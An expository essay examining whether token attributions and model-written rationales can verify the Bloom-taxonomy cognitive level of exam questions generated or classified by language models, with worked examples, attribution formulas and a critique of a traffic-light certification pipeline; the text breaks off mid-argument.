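# Token attributions and rationales as evidence of the cognitive level behind a language model's answer

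## Cognitive levels and what there is to verify

Teachers and examiners sort exam questions by *cognitive level*, the usual name for the kind of thinking a question requires. Giving the date of a battle requires recall, while explaining why two eyewitnesses describe the same battle differently requires analysis.

A lecturer can now ask a large language model to write ten questions at the level of analysis, or to identify the level of a finished question. The model may get the level wrong in either case, so some developers attach an explanation as proof. Some explanations score each word of the question by its influence on the model's decision, and others are justifications that the model writes in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether either kind can prove anything about the level, partly because "the level is verified" can mean several things.

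### Three ways to sort questions

Most work on this subject uses Bloom's taxonomy. Benjamin Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share test questions so that each would have less work preparing its annual exams. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) describes how a group of measurement specialists met about twice a year from 1949 to work out a common scheme, published in 1956. David Krathwohl belonged to that group and later edited the 2001 revision with Lorin Anderson.

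The revision has six levels. The definitions below follow Anderson and Krathwohl's *A Taxonomy for Learning, Teaching, and Assessing* (2001). The examples come from that book and from *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), an article by Mayer, one of the book's co-authors.

| Level | What the student has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieve knowledge from long-term memory | Name the poet who wrote *The Charge of the Light Brigade* |
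| Understand | Construct meaning from a text, a talk or a picture | Summarize a videotape about the French Revolution |
| Apply | Carry out a procedure | Divide 784 by 15 |
| Analyze | Break material into parts and work out how they relate to each other and to the whole | Decide whether a report on the Amazon takes a pro-environment or a pro-business view |
| Evaluate | Judge something by criteria and standards | Decide whether a chemist's conclusion follows from the results |
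| Create | Put elements together into a new whole | Plan a research paper on a historical topic |

The levels run loosely from simple to complex. In the 1956 version, a student had to master each level before the next, but the revisers relaxed this and let the levels overlap. For instance, Krathwohl notes that explaining how something works, which counts as Understand, can be more complex than carrying out a familiar procedure, which counts as Apply. The levels contain nineteen smaller named processes. Comparing two things, a little surprisingly, belongs to Understand. Analyze covers differentiating (telling relevant from irrelevant parts), organizing, and attributing (working out an author's point of view or intent).

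Mayer separates Remember from the five levels above it. Remember concerns retention, the ability to give material back much as the teacher presented it. The other five concern transfer, the ability to use the material on something new. After a lesson on Ohm's law, a teacher might test retention by asking for the formula, and transfer by asking students to rearrange a circuit so that more current flows. The level of a question therefore depends partly on what the student has already seen. Mayer suggests asking art students for an example of impressionism, but says it must be one that wasn't in the textbook or the class. Otherwise the students could simply remember it. *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (2018), a teaching summary of the 2001 book, gives the general rule that a question reaches the higher levels only if memory alone won't produce the correct answer.

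Two other schemes appear in the research. One is the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), which John Biggs and Kevin Collis developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It classifies a question or answer by how many ideas it contains and whether they connect. The University of Auckland's *Cognitive Processes in asTTle* (2004) illustrates the four SOLO levels with questions about Picasso's painting *Guernica*: who painted it (unistructural, one idea), which compositional principles Picasso used (multistructural, several separate ideas), how its theme relates to a current event (relational, connected ideas), and what Picasso was saying through it (extended abstract, a step beyond the given material).

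The Task Analysis Guide (Stein and Smith, 1998) is for mathematics only. Its four categories are Memorization, Procedures without Connections, Procedures with Connections, and Doing Mathematics. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) shows with examples how similar tasks in different categories can be. Stating ½ and ¼ as percents is Memorization, converting 3/8 to a percent by a standard method is Procedures without Connections, finding a percent with the help of a 10 × 10 grid is Procedures with Connections, and shading part of a rectangle and explaining how to get the percent from the diagram is Doing Mathematics.

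### A question whose verb misleads

Here is an invented exam question, or *item*, from a first course in programming:

> Compare stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3.

Stacks and queues both store a program's data. A stack returns the newest entry first, like a pile of plates, and a queue returns the oldest first, like a line at a shop.

The verb "compare" is customarily associated with Analyze. Stanny (2016), in *Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy*, collected thirty web lists that match verbs to Bloom levels for teachers. Twenty-four of them put "compare" under Analyze, eighteen under Evaluate and eleven under Understand (a list can name the same verb more than once). Only the Understand entries match the 2001 book. So the training data of a model that has learned from material like this will have linked "compare" with Analyze more often than with any other level.

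But suppose the table in chapter 3 already lists the differences row by row. A student who has learned the table can then answer from recall, so the item is at the Remember level. If the table instead describes each structure separately, the student has to work out the comparison, and the item is at Understand or Analyze, depending on whose classification of "compare" one follows. The item's wording doesn't show which case holds. Finding out requires reading chapter 3, which a model that receives only the item can't do.

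Verbs do carry some information about cognitive level. Iowa State University's *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*, a guide for teachers, explains that the verb in a learning objective generally refers to the intended cognitive process. That seems fair as a guide to the *intended level*, the level the question writer had in mind. But a writer can intend analysis and still produce a question that can be answered from memory. "Compare" is therefore a *surface cue*, a feature of the wording that often accompanies a level but doesn't make the item require it. Stanny gives an example with the verb "recognize". Recognizing the definition of a technical term is low-level work, but recognizing a professional situation that creates a conflict of interest may be high-level work.

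### Labels, token attributions and rationales

A *classifier* is a model that assigns a cognitive level to an item. It may be the same model that wrote the item (the *generator*) or a separate one. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) uses separate models. The generator writes a multiple-choice question and labels it with an intended level, and then a classifier trained on annotated educational data predicts the question's level.

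The classifier outputs a label and a confidence. Typically the model gives each of the six levels a number between 0 and 1, with the six numbers adding up to 1. The label is the level with the largest number, and the confidence is that number. For the stacks item, the output might be "Analyze, 0.93". This can safely be read as a 93 percent chance that the item demands analysis only if somebody has compared the classifier's confidence with human labels on similar items and found that labels at 0.93 are right about 93 percent of the time. Without such a check, the number only describes how highly the model scored that label relative to the other five.

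Language models first split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word like "table" is usually one token, and a rarer word may become two or three. A *token attribution* gives each input token a score meant to show how much it influenced the output. Some methods compute the scores by removing or altering words and measuring how the model's confidence changes, and others trace influence through the model's internal calculations. Software can then display the high-scoring tokens in bold or in color. In the stacks item, for example, it might highlight "Compare" but not "table".

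A *rationale* is an explanation in ordinary language that a model writes for its own answer. For the stacks item it might read: "This question requires students to break two data structures down into their properties and examine how those properties relate." A generator writes a rationale for the level it aimed at, while a classifier writes one for the level it assigned to a finished item. If one model does both jobs, the two rationales may look identical, but they explain different decisions.

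### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's answer, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. Readers can directly judge only plausibility, and can easily mistake it for faithfulness.

The rationale just quoted, about breaking data structures down into their properties, borrows the taxonomy's own definition of Analyze, and a busy lecturer would probably accept it. But if the classifier in fact answers "Analyze" whenever an item begins with "Compare", even when the rest of the sentence is nonsense, then the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, an attribution might give nearly all the weight to the full stop at the end of the item, because in the training data the Analyze questions happened to end in full stops and the others in question marks. A lecturer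 would dismiss this as a glitch, but it would be the more useful of the two explanations, since it shows that nobody should rely on the classifier.

Neither word means *correct*. Fox and colleagues print an answer from ChatGPT that shows the difference. The task asked for the decimal and percent equivalents of ½ and ¼, and the researchers' experts class it as Memorization. The two fractions went missing when ChatGPT read the file. ChatGPT noted the gap, wrote that it made no difference to the analysis, and classified the task as Procedures without Connections, with a fluent justification about routine conversions and a clearly prescribed procedure. The missing fractions probably explain the wrong label, since many students know by heart that a half is 50 percent, but few know 3/8 that way. Yet the explanation may have been fully faithful, because ChatGPT had no fractions to go on and openly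 based the label on the structure of the task. A reader who checked only whether the explanation matched the model's basis for the label would then have missed the error.

Fox and colleagues warn that explanations like this are likely to persuade novice teachers. Their experts checked some of the tools' reasoning line by line against the Task Analysis Guide. This tested whether the reasoning was right but not whether it produced the label, and the two are easy to confuse.

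### What "verified" can mean

Someone who announces that an explanation has verified the level of an item could be making any of three claims.

One claim to verify is that the label is correct, meaning that the item demands the cognitive level the label names. The usual evidence is how experts label the same item, and this evidence is weaker where the experts disagree. An explanation can help a reviewer check the label even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model chose it. For example, if a rationale mentions a table in chapter 3, a reviewer who looks at the table will be better informed.

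**The model chose the label for the right reason.** For the stacks item, a right reason would have to involve whether the student already has the comparison available. A classifier that labels every "compare" question "Analyze" will often be correct, because authors often use that verb for questions that call for analysis, but it will stop working when authors' habits change. Supporting this claim requires evidence about the model, such as whether the label changes when someone deletes the verb or adds that the table already lists the differences.

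**Whoever answers the item does that kind of thinking.** This claim is about the student or model taking the exam. The University of Auckland report criticizes Bloom's taxonomy for presupposing that a question at one level will draw an answer at the same level. A student may give a very deep answer when asked to describe the subject matter of *Guernica*, and a superficial one when asked for an opinion of it. On the stacks item, a student who memorized the table recalls the comparison, while one who skipped chapter 3 has to reason it out.

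The answerer may also work at more than one level. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used a language model to assign a Bloom level to each step in the working that seven reasoning models wrote before their final answers to mathematics problems. Apply accounted for 27 to 44 percent of the steps, depending on the model, and every model also had substantial shares of Remember, Understand, Analyze and Evaluate. If that is typical, "the thinking this item produces" will often be a mixture of levels, and a single label can at best name the level that matters most.

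Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. If ten lecturers who know the textbook agreed that the stacks item belongs at the Remember level, that would be strong evidence for the label, but not for how a classifier reached it. The student who skipped chapter 3 would also still be reasoning. If an excellent attribution method proved that the word "Compare" produced the label "Analyze", that would be good evidence about the model's reason, and it should make one trust the label less. Readers can therefore disagree about whether a display of highlighted verbs is confirmation or a warning, even when they all read it accurately.

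There are four views on how to use these signals. Yaacoub and colleagues would certify an item automatically when the classifier's confidence is high, the rationale is complete, the attribution fits the intended level and no bias or ethical flag appears. Others doubt that attributions, which score individual words, are reliable enough for this. Some would trust rationales within limits that testing has to establish. Others would rather examine the internal activity that produces the model's label.

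## The case for certifying a level when several signals agree

A lecturer can ask a language model for five hundred questions, each labeled with a cognitive level, but may have little time to check the labels. Yaacoub and colleagues start from that problem. They concede that a model's rationale can be fluent and still misdescribe the decision behind it, and note that most level classifiers output only a label, which gives a lecturer nothing to examine. They therefore collect several signals produced in different ways and let an item skip human review only if none of the signals looks wrong. This is an improvement over accepting whatever level the generator states.

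They also write for accreditors, who vet degree programmes and want a record of how exam questions were produced, and they warn that regulators increasingly class educational assessment as high-risk. The European Union's AI Act does list systems intended to evaluate people's learning outcomes as high-risk, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It is less clear whether a system that sorts questions, rather than students, counts as evaluating learning outcomes.

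### How an item gets its color

The generator is asked to write one multiple-choice question with a correct option and three plausible wrong ones (distractors). In the same reply, it gives the question's intended cognitive level and a rationale.

The separate classifier then returns its own level and confidence for the finished question, with the most influential words highlighted. Yaacoub and colleagues mention LIME and SHAP, two standard attribution methods that work by altering the input, but they don't say which method produced the highlights in their trial. Software can compare the highlighted words and the rationale with lists of verbs that teachers associate with each level. All of this goes into a record, along with the model version, the prompt, the date and any reviewer's notes.

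Rules then sort the item like a traffic light.

| Color | Grounds | What happens to the item |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Confidence of 0.90 or more, a complete rationale, highlights that fit the intended level, and no bias or ethical flag | It goes straight into the item bank, marked as certified |
| Yellow | Confidence from 0.60 to 0.89, an incomplete or unconvincing rationale, disagreement between generator and classifier, suspicious highlights (for example "overreliance on superficial cues"), or a minor bias flag | An instructor or subject expert reviews it |
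| Red | Confidence below 0.60, a rationale that contradicts the question or its options, highlights on irrelevant or misleading words, or a serious bias risk | Staff discard it, or the generator tries again |

Yaacoub and colleagues call the thresholds illustrative in one place and calibrated on computer science questions in another. They don't report how often a label at 0.90 was correct, so the number is hard to interpret.

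The rule about superficial cues is the most interesting one because it would use the highlights to detect when a classifier relied on the wrong features, and send those items to a human. But somebody has to decide which features are wrong. Yaacoub and colleagues give question length as an example of a superficial pattern and verbs that indicate analysis as an example of an appropriate cue, so highlighting one of those verbs would count as confirmation of the classifier's label.

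Suppose the generator aimed the stacks item at Analyze and wrote the rationale about breaking two data structures down into their properties. The classifier returns "Analyze, 0.93" and highlights "Compare", which is on the verb list for Analyze. Nobody has raised a bias flag. The item is green even if the table in chapter 3 makes it a recall question, because no step in the pipeline checks that table.

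### The trial on 500 questions

Yaacoub and colleagues ran the pipeline on 500 generated multiple-choice questions about operating systems, data structures and algorithms, databases, networks and basic programming. The classifier's confidence was high (0.90 or more) for 214 items, medium for 203 and low (below 0.60) for 83. After applying all the rules, the pipeline marked 198 items green, 215 yellow and 87 red.

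These counts roughly show how much the extra signals contributed. Confidence alone would have made 214 items green, 203 yellow and 83 red. If the software applied the thresholds as written, the rationales, highlights, disagreement check and bias flags together changed the color of only 16 to 20 of the 500 items in this trial. These signals may still carry information, since yellow items often had vague rationales or conflicting labels as well as middling confidence.

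Yaacoub and colleagues report that high-confidence items typically had clear cognitive verbs, while low-confidence ones often had ambiguous phrasing or no explicit sign of what they demanded. So the score may partly measure how conventional a question's wording is, which is useful to know but different from its cognitive level.

Instructors then reviewed 100 of the yellow items. They approved 38 unchanged, approved 41 after minor edits and rejected 21. The edits dealt with ambiguous questions, distractors that were too similar, and wrong claims about the level in the rationales. Yaacoub and colleagues don't report these problems separately, so we can't calculate an error rate for levels from these figures. The figures do suggest that it was sensible to have instructors review yellow items, since 62 of the 100 were edited or rejected.

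Reviews also went faster with the rationale and highlights, taking about 44 seconds per item instead of about 64. Reviewers said these displays helped them diagnose problems with the level. I expect any well-organized display would help somewhat, and a persuasive but wrong rationale would also shorten a review. Yaacoub and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the faster and slower decisions.

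One item shows the value of layered checking more clearly than the totals do. The generator produced the question for the Analyze level, but the classifier predicted Apply and highlighted operational verbs ("use", "apply") rather than words about relationships, which one would expect in an analysis question. A reviewer agreed that the question didn't require analysis, moved it down a level and approved it after a small edit. A lecturer who relied on the generator's label would have put it in the exam as an analysis question.

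This item went to a human because its two labels disagreed. The highlights then gave a good indication of where the problem was, but they would not always do so. For example, the invented question "Use the log below to work out which of the two programs caused the crash" begins with "use" but calls for analysis. In another case from the trial, the highlights fell heavily on one of the distractors, which reviewers found was accidentally a correct answer. This was a real flaw in the item, but it had nothing to do with the cognitive level.

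### Nobody checked the green items

Yaacoub and colleagues report human review of only the yellow items. Their results therefore don't show how many of the 198 certified items have the wrong level, or how many of the 87 rejected items were good questions. This gap is serious because the certificate matters most for items that no human reviews.

Experts could also fill this gap quickly. At 64 seconds per item, they could label 100 randomly chosen green items in under two hours, without seeing the pipeline's output. If they found no wrong levels, the error rate among green items would be below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If they found fifteen, the estimated error rate would be 15 percent, too high for the institution's certificate to mean much.

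Even the size of the green group is slightly uncertain. It is 198 of 500, or 39.6 percent, in the results, but the auto-certified share is 42 percent in the passage on saved workload. The 42 percent may come from the similar share of items with high confidence, which is 42.8 percent.

Yaacoub and colleagues also report no test of whether either kind of explanation is faithful, such as deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes. They write that highlights complement a rationale by "grounding" it in quantitative evidence, which seems to me a mistake, because the rationale is about the generator's decision and the highlights are about the classifier's. Neither is evidence of why the other model chose its level, even when they appear to agree, as when the rationale mentions comparing trade-offs and the highlight falls on "compare".

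The rules refer to several signals, but the evidence about the level therefore comes from only two sources. The generator supplies the intended level and the rationale together, so one would expect them to match whether or not they are right. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, show how strong this effect can be with a related pair of labels. They had two models write 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses, each with a difficulty rating and a Bloom level. The two labels had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean they ordered the questions identically. But when students answered 311 of the questions in class, how hard they found the questions had a correlation of 0.06 with the difficulty rating and 0.02 with the Bloom level.

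The two low figures are weak evidence about cognitive levels. Recalling an obscure fact can be harder than an easy piece of analysis, and everybody answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly, which left little variation to predict. The 0.90 is more relevant. An and Wang attribute it to the model producing both labels at once. A model also gives a level and its rationale in a single reply, so agreement between them should count as almost no evidence. Agreement between the generator and the classifier can be stronger evidence if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

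### How good is the second opinion?

The case therefore depends mostly on the classifier. Yaacoub and colleagues do not report its accuracy on the trial items. Their chapter cites an earlier classifier from the same group but does not say that the trial used it. *Assessing AI-Generated Questions' Alignment with Cognitive Frameworks in Educational Assessment* (Yaacoub, Da-Rugna and Assaghir, 2025) reports 91 percent accuracy for that earlier classifier, which is DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to assign Bloom levels.

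That is a high figure, but the questions were unusually easy to sort. A Google model had written all 3,691 of them from prompts built around verbs for each level, such as "define" and "list" for the lowest and "analyze" and "differentiate" for Analysis. Each question's label was the level its prompt had asked for, and experts reviewed a random sample. A classifier could do well by learning which verbs were used in the prompts for each level. The team also tried a simple statistical model that used only measures such as length, readability and variety of vocabulary, and it got about 60 percent right across the six levels, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. Question length, which the 2026 chapter calls a superficial pattern, was evidently a strong predictor of the label.

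Classifiers also perform worse on questions from collections they weren't trained on. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, trained classifiers on each of five collections of labeled questions and tested them on the other four. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses items at a level or wrongly assigns items to it. A classifier based on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on held-out questions from its own collection. Its score was 0.28 lower on average on the other collections.

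One part of that experiment closely resembles the certification pipeline. Humans wrote the questions in four of the collections, and language models wrote those in the fifth. When Faraji and colleagues trained the BERT classifier on a human-written collection and tested it on the model-written one, it scored between 0.36 and 0.68. They attribute the lower scores to the subjectivity of Bloom labels, which vary with the teacher and the course. If they are right, a classifier may be accurately learning one group's labeling habits, and an institution that adopts it adopts those habits too. Yaacoub and colleagues recommend new validation data and new thresholds for each discipline. Faraji and colleagues' results suggest doing the same for each new source of questions within a discipline.

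### Earlier classifiers with highlights

Researchers were adding highlights to Bloom classifiers some years before anyone proposed using them to certify items. In *An explainable attention-based bidirectional GRU model for pedagogical classification of MOOCs* (2022), Sebbaq and El Faddouli classified 2,400 learning objectives from online courses with 90.62 percent accuracy. Their network had an attention layer, which lets a model weight words differently depending on context. It could classify objectives whose verbs are commonly used at more than one level, but the same network without the layer could not. They also used LIME to display the most important words. These results are some evidence that a classifier can learn more than a verb list, at least for objectives, whose wording tends to be more regular than that of exam questions.

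Highlights can also reveal that a classifier relies on odd cues. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) used LIME to identify the most indicative words for a Bloom classifier that was about 80 percent accurate on test questions. The words for Knowledge, the lowest level in the 1956 scheme, included "what", "who", "in" and proper names such as "Santiago", while those for Analysis included "compare", "difference" and "how". A lecturer would be right to distrust a classifier that treats "Santiago" as a sign of recall, and a rule about superficial cues would probably catch this problem. Such a rule is harder to apply to the Analysis words, because they look like good reasons but may be no better than the name of a city.

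*eXplainable AI Framework for Automated Lesson Plan Generation* (2025), the largest of these projects, describes a classifier for the objectives in 3,000 lesson plans, with an F1 of 91.8 percent. Ten educators reviewed SHAP and attention-weight explanations for 50 of its predictions. In "Critique the role of government in economic policy", for example, "critique" and "economic policy" scored highly. The educators said the highlighted words matched their intuition 82 percent of the time and rated the explanations clear and convincing in 84 percent of cases.

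These results are good evidence that the highlights are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because the educators compared them with their own expectations. A method that simply highlighted the main verb of every objective might have satisfied them nearly as often. This matters more in the certification scheme, where the highlights are among the conditions for removing the human decision-maker, than in the earlier projects, where they only informed that person's decision.

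### Writing for a level and recognizing it

Another reason not to rely on the generator's own label is that language models may write for a level without being good at recognizing it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Memorization to Creation*. They tested six models, five of them small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one set-up, a model received a computer science question, named its level, and wrote a new question meant to match its topic and level. Three OpenAI models judged the results by majority vote.

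Only 32 to 40 percent of the usable new questions matched the level of the original. When the prompt stated the level, the range was 36 to 58 percent. The misses tended to be too high, often by two levels or more. When the models labeled existing questions, they erred in the other direction, frequently labeling Analyze and Create questions as Understand or Apply. Across the six models, those better at naming the level of the original question tended to be worse at writing a new one to match. Wang and colleagues think the models classify by shallow cues such as trigger verbs, but tend to write abstract, demanding questions whatever level the prompt asks for.

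If this is right, it supports checking the generator's claim separately. It also makes the "Analyze" item from the trial seem less clear-cut, because a classifier that puts an analysis question at Apply is making the same kind of mistake as these models. The reviewer agreed with the classifier, but Yaacoub and colleagues had already shown reviewers its prediction and highlights.

I wouldn't put much weight on the negative correlation, because it rests on six models and the measurements are unreliable. The levels of the original computer science questions came from a verb list, so a model that considered more than the verb could be marked wrong. On a set of social science questions, the automatic Bloom labels agreed with human experts' labels only 47 percent of the time on average. Errors by the judges may explain some of the apparent gap between writing and recognizing.

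Newer models seem to recognize levels better. Faraji and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which scored between 0.71 and 0.76 across the five collections without examples, and between 0.76 and 0.84 with examples and typical verbs that experts had chosen for each collection. On the model-written questions, its score rose from 0.75 to 0.82, well above the BERT classifiers trained on human questions. An institution building the pipeline might reasonably use a large model for the second opinion, but it should not have the same model write the questions, because a generator and a verifier that interpret "compare" the same way will agree on the stacks item every time.

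## What token attribution can and cannot show

Two models that label the stacks item "Analyze" may both have relied on its verb, "Compare." Token attribution should reveal this, since it scores each word by its influence on the label. In the certification scheme, however, a highlight on "Compare" counts in the item's favor. How informative the highlight is depends on how the software calculates it.

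### Scores from removing words

Here are invented scores that a classifier might give "Analyze" for the full stacks item and for versions that omit the verb, the phrase about chapter 3, or both.

| Version of the item | Score for "Analyze" |
|---|---|
| Stacks and queues. | 0.20 |
| Compare stacks and queues. | 0.78 |
| Stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3. | 0.30 |
| Compare stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3. | 0.80 |

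The simplest method, *occlusion*, removes one part from the full item and records how far the score drops:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } i)$$

Here $x$ is the item and $f$ is the classifier's score for "Analyze". The verb gets 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and the chapter phrase gets 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. Anyone who can run the classifier can check these numbers. But occlusion understates the importance of words that provide the same evidence. In "Compare and contrast stacks and queues", deleting either verb might leave the score almost unchanged because the other verb remains. Both verbs would then get an attribution near zero, even if together they determine the label.

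*Shapley values* deal with this by sharing the credit. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. The method imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes when it arrives. If the verb comes first, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.78, a gain of 0.58. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.54. The chapter phrase gains 0.10 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so its value is 0.06. For any number of parts $n$, the formula is

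$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is any group of parts that doesn't include part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ arrive before part $i$.

The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the full item's score (0.80) and the score with neither part (0.20). This property is called *completeness*, and it makes the values look like a full account of the decision. Calculating exact values for every token requires running a version of the item for each possible combination of tokens. The stacks item has about 13 tokens, counting punctuation, so it would need 2¹³ = 8,192 versions. SHAP, the usual software for this, estimates the values from a sample of them.

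*LIME* also runs the classifier on many versions of the item with random words missing. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the score:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Bigl[f(z) - \bigl(w_0 + \textstyle\sum_i w_i z_i\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

Each $z$ is one version of the item, with $z_i$ equal to 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights $w_i$ are the attributions. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes versions close to the original count for more, and the user chooses how much more. If all four versions of the stacks item count equally, LIME gives 0.54 and 0.06, the same as Shapley. If the version with neither part counts for almost nothing, it gives about 0.50 and 0.02, the same as occlusion.

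### Scores from gradients

Other methods look inside the model. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the *gradient* measures how fast the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient for a token by the token's own numbers and adds up the results:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Computing the gradients takes very little compute, because one backward pass through the network covers all tokens. The method's weakness is saturation. When a classifier is nearly certain, small changes hardly move the score, so even the decisive word can get a gradient near zero.

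*Integrated gradients* tries to fix this by starting from a baseline $b$, an input with no information such as all zeros, and moving in a straight line to the real item. It averages the gradients along the way:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(b + \alpha (x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

These scores are also complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the item's score and the baseline's. If the classifier's score varied smoothly and evenly between the four invented values, gradient times input would give 0.50 and 0.02, and integrated gradients would give 0.54 and 0.06. A real network's score varies much less regularly between such points, so the methods can differ a lot.

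Attention weights control how much each token draws on the others as the model processes the text. They look like a substitute that needs even less extra computation, because the model computes them anyway, but whether they explain anything is disputed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention depends on how one defines and tests an explanation.

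### Reading the scores for the stacks item

A lecturer who sees all four scores can tell that the chapter phrase had almost no effect on this classifier, since it never moved the score by more than 0.10. If the table in chapter 3 lists the differences row by row, that phrase is what makes the item a recall question. It should then have lowered the score for "Analyze", but it raised it slightly.

Most displays would make this hard to notice because they bold only the high-scoring words. The lecturer would see "Compare" in bold and would have to realize that something else should be bold too. A display that also marked the words with almost no influence would be more useful for checking cognitive levels.

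The scores don't show how the classifier used the verb. One classifier might look up "compare" in a list of analysis verbs it has in effect memorized. Another might have learned that comparing usually means relating the properties of two things, and might be able to recognize exceptions. Both would give the verb a high score, and so would a human expert. Without "Compare", the item is just "Stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3", which doesn't ask for anything, so nobody can say what kind of thinking it requires. A highlighted verb is therefore compatible with both a shallow rule and real understanding. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defends some uses of attribution but acknowledges that such scores reveal neither the logic of the model nor the interactions between parts of the input.

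Telling the two classifiers apart requires keeping the verb and changing the words around it. A lecturer could replace the chapter phrase with "using only the two programs below". If the table had made this a recall question, a classifier that takes the whole task into account should now give "Analyze" a clearly higher score, while one that looks up verbs would give it nearly the same score as before.

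### What a missing word is compared with

All of these scores depend on how the software removes a word. It can delete the verb, replace it with a placeholder, or substitute another word. Suppose that "Compare stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3" scores 0.80 for "Analyze", and that the score falls to 0.05 when "List" replaces "Compare" but only to 0.79 when "Contrast" does. The influence of "Compare" is then 0.75 by the first substitution and 0.01 by the second. Both numbers are right, but the first measures the difference between comparing and listing, and the second measures the difference between two near-synonyms.

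*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions and recommends that researchers report the baseline and how they removed words along with the scores. It describes two main ways to fill the gap left by a removed word. One inserts a fixed or randomly drawn replacement, which may produce nonsense. The other averages over the texts that could plausibly contain the remaining words, which keeps the input realistic but requires estimating which texts are plausible. The two agree only when the parts of an input are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence practically never are.

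Shilpika and colleagues take the second route for language models. They compare the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token could be anything:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The model supplies the probability of each possible replacement. If it gives "Contrast" a high probability as the first word of the stacks item, "Compare" gets less credit, because a likely alternative would have led to the same label. This seems a sensible definition of influence, but the evidence for it is still limited, since it has been tried on eight models with only seven prompts.

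Deleting words can also produce text unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Nobody would set "Stacks and queues, as in the table in chapter 3" as a question, so a classifier trained on exam questions has probably never seen anything like it. Its score of 0.30 may reflect the unfamiliar wording more than the loss of the verb. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a stated kind of change within a stated tolerance, and the changed inputs are of a kind the model saw in training. Removal methods fail the second condition. Gradient methods fail the first, because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of changing a whole word. The paper proposes training models on masked text from the start, which doesn't help with a classifier that already exists.

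Attribution methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues compare several methods on the same model and film review. The word "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from one gradient method, the lowest from both LIME and gradient times input, and a middling score from integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

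Defenders of token attribution can reply that some disagreement between methods is to be expected because they measure different things. That is a fair reply to a researcher who chose the method with a question in mind, but a lecturer who sees a bold word in a review screen usually doesn't know what the bolding measures.

### The same scores from different classifiers

Even with the baseline settled, the scores can mislead. Here is a second invented classifier beside the first.

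| Parts present | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Verb only | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Chapter phrase only | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Shapley value of the verb* | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| *Shapley value of the phrase* | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The Shapley values are identical, but deleting the chapter phrase lowers the first classifier's score by 0.02 and the second's by 0.30. In the second classifier, the phrase lowers the score when the verb is absent and raises it when the verb is present. The Shapley value averages these effects, so they mostly cancel out. A lecturer who takes 0.06 to mean "the classifier ignored this phrase" would therefore be badly wrong about the second classifier, although right about the first.

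Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It covers every method that is both complete and linear. *Linear* here means that if a model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the same score as it would on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorem concerns someone who looks at a feature's score and tries to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves when that feature changes a little, for example whether the output rises or falls. For any such decision rule,

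$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

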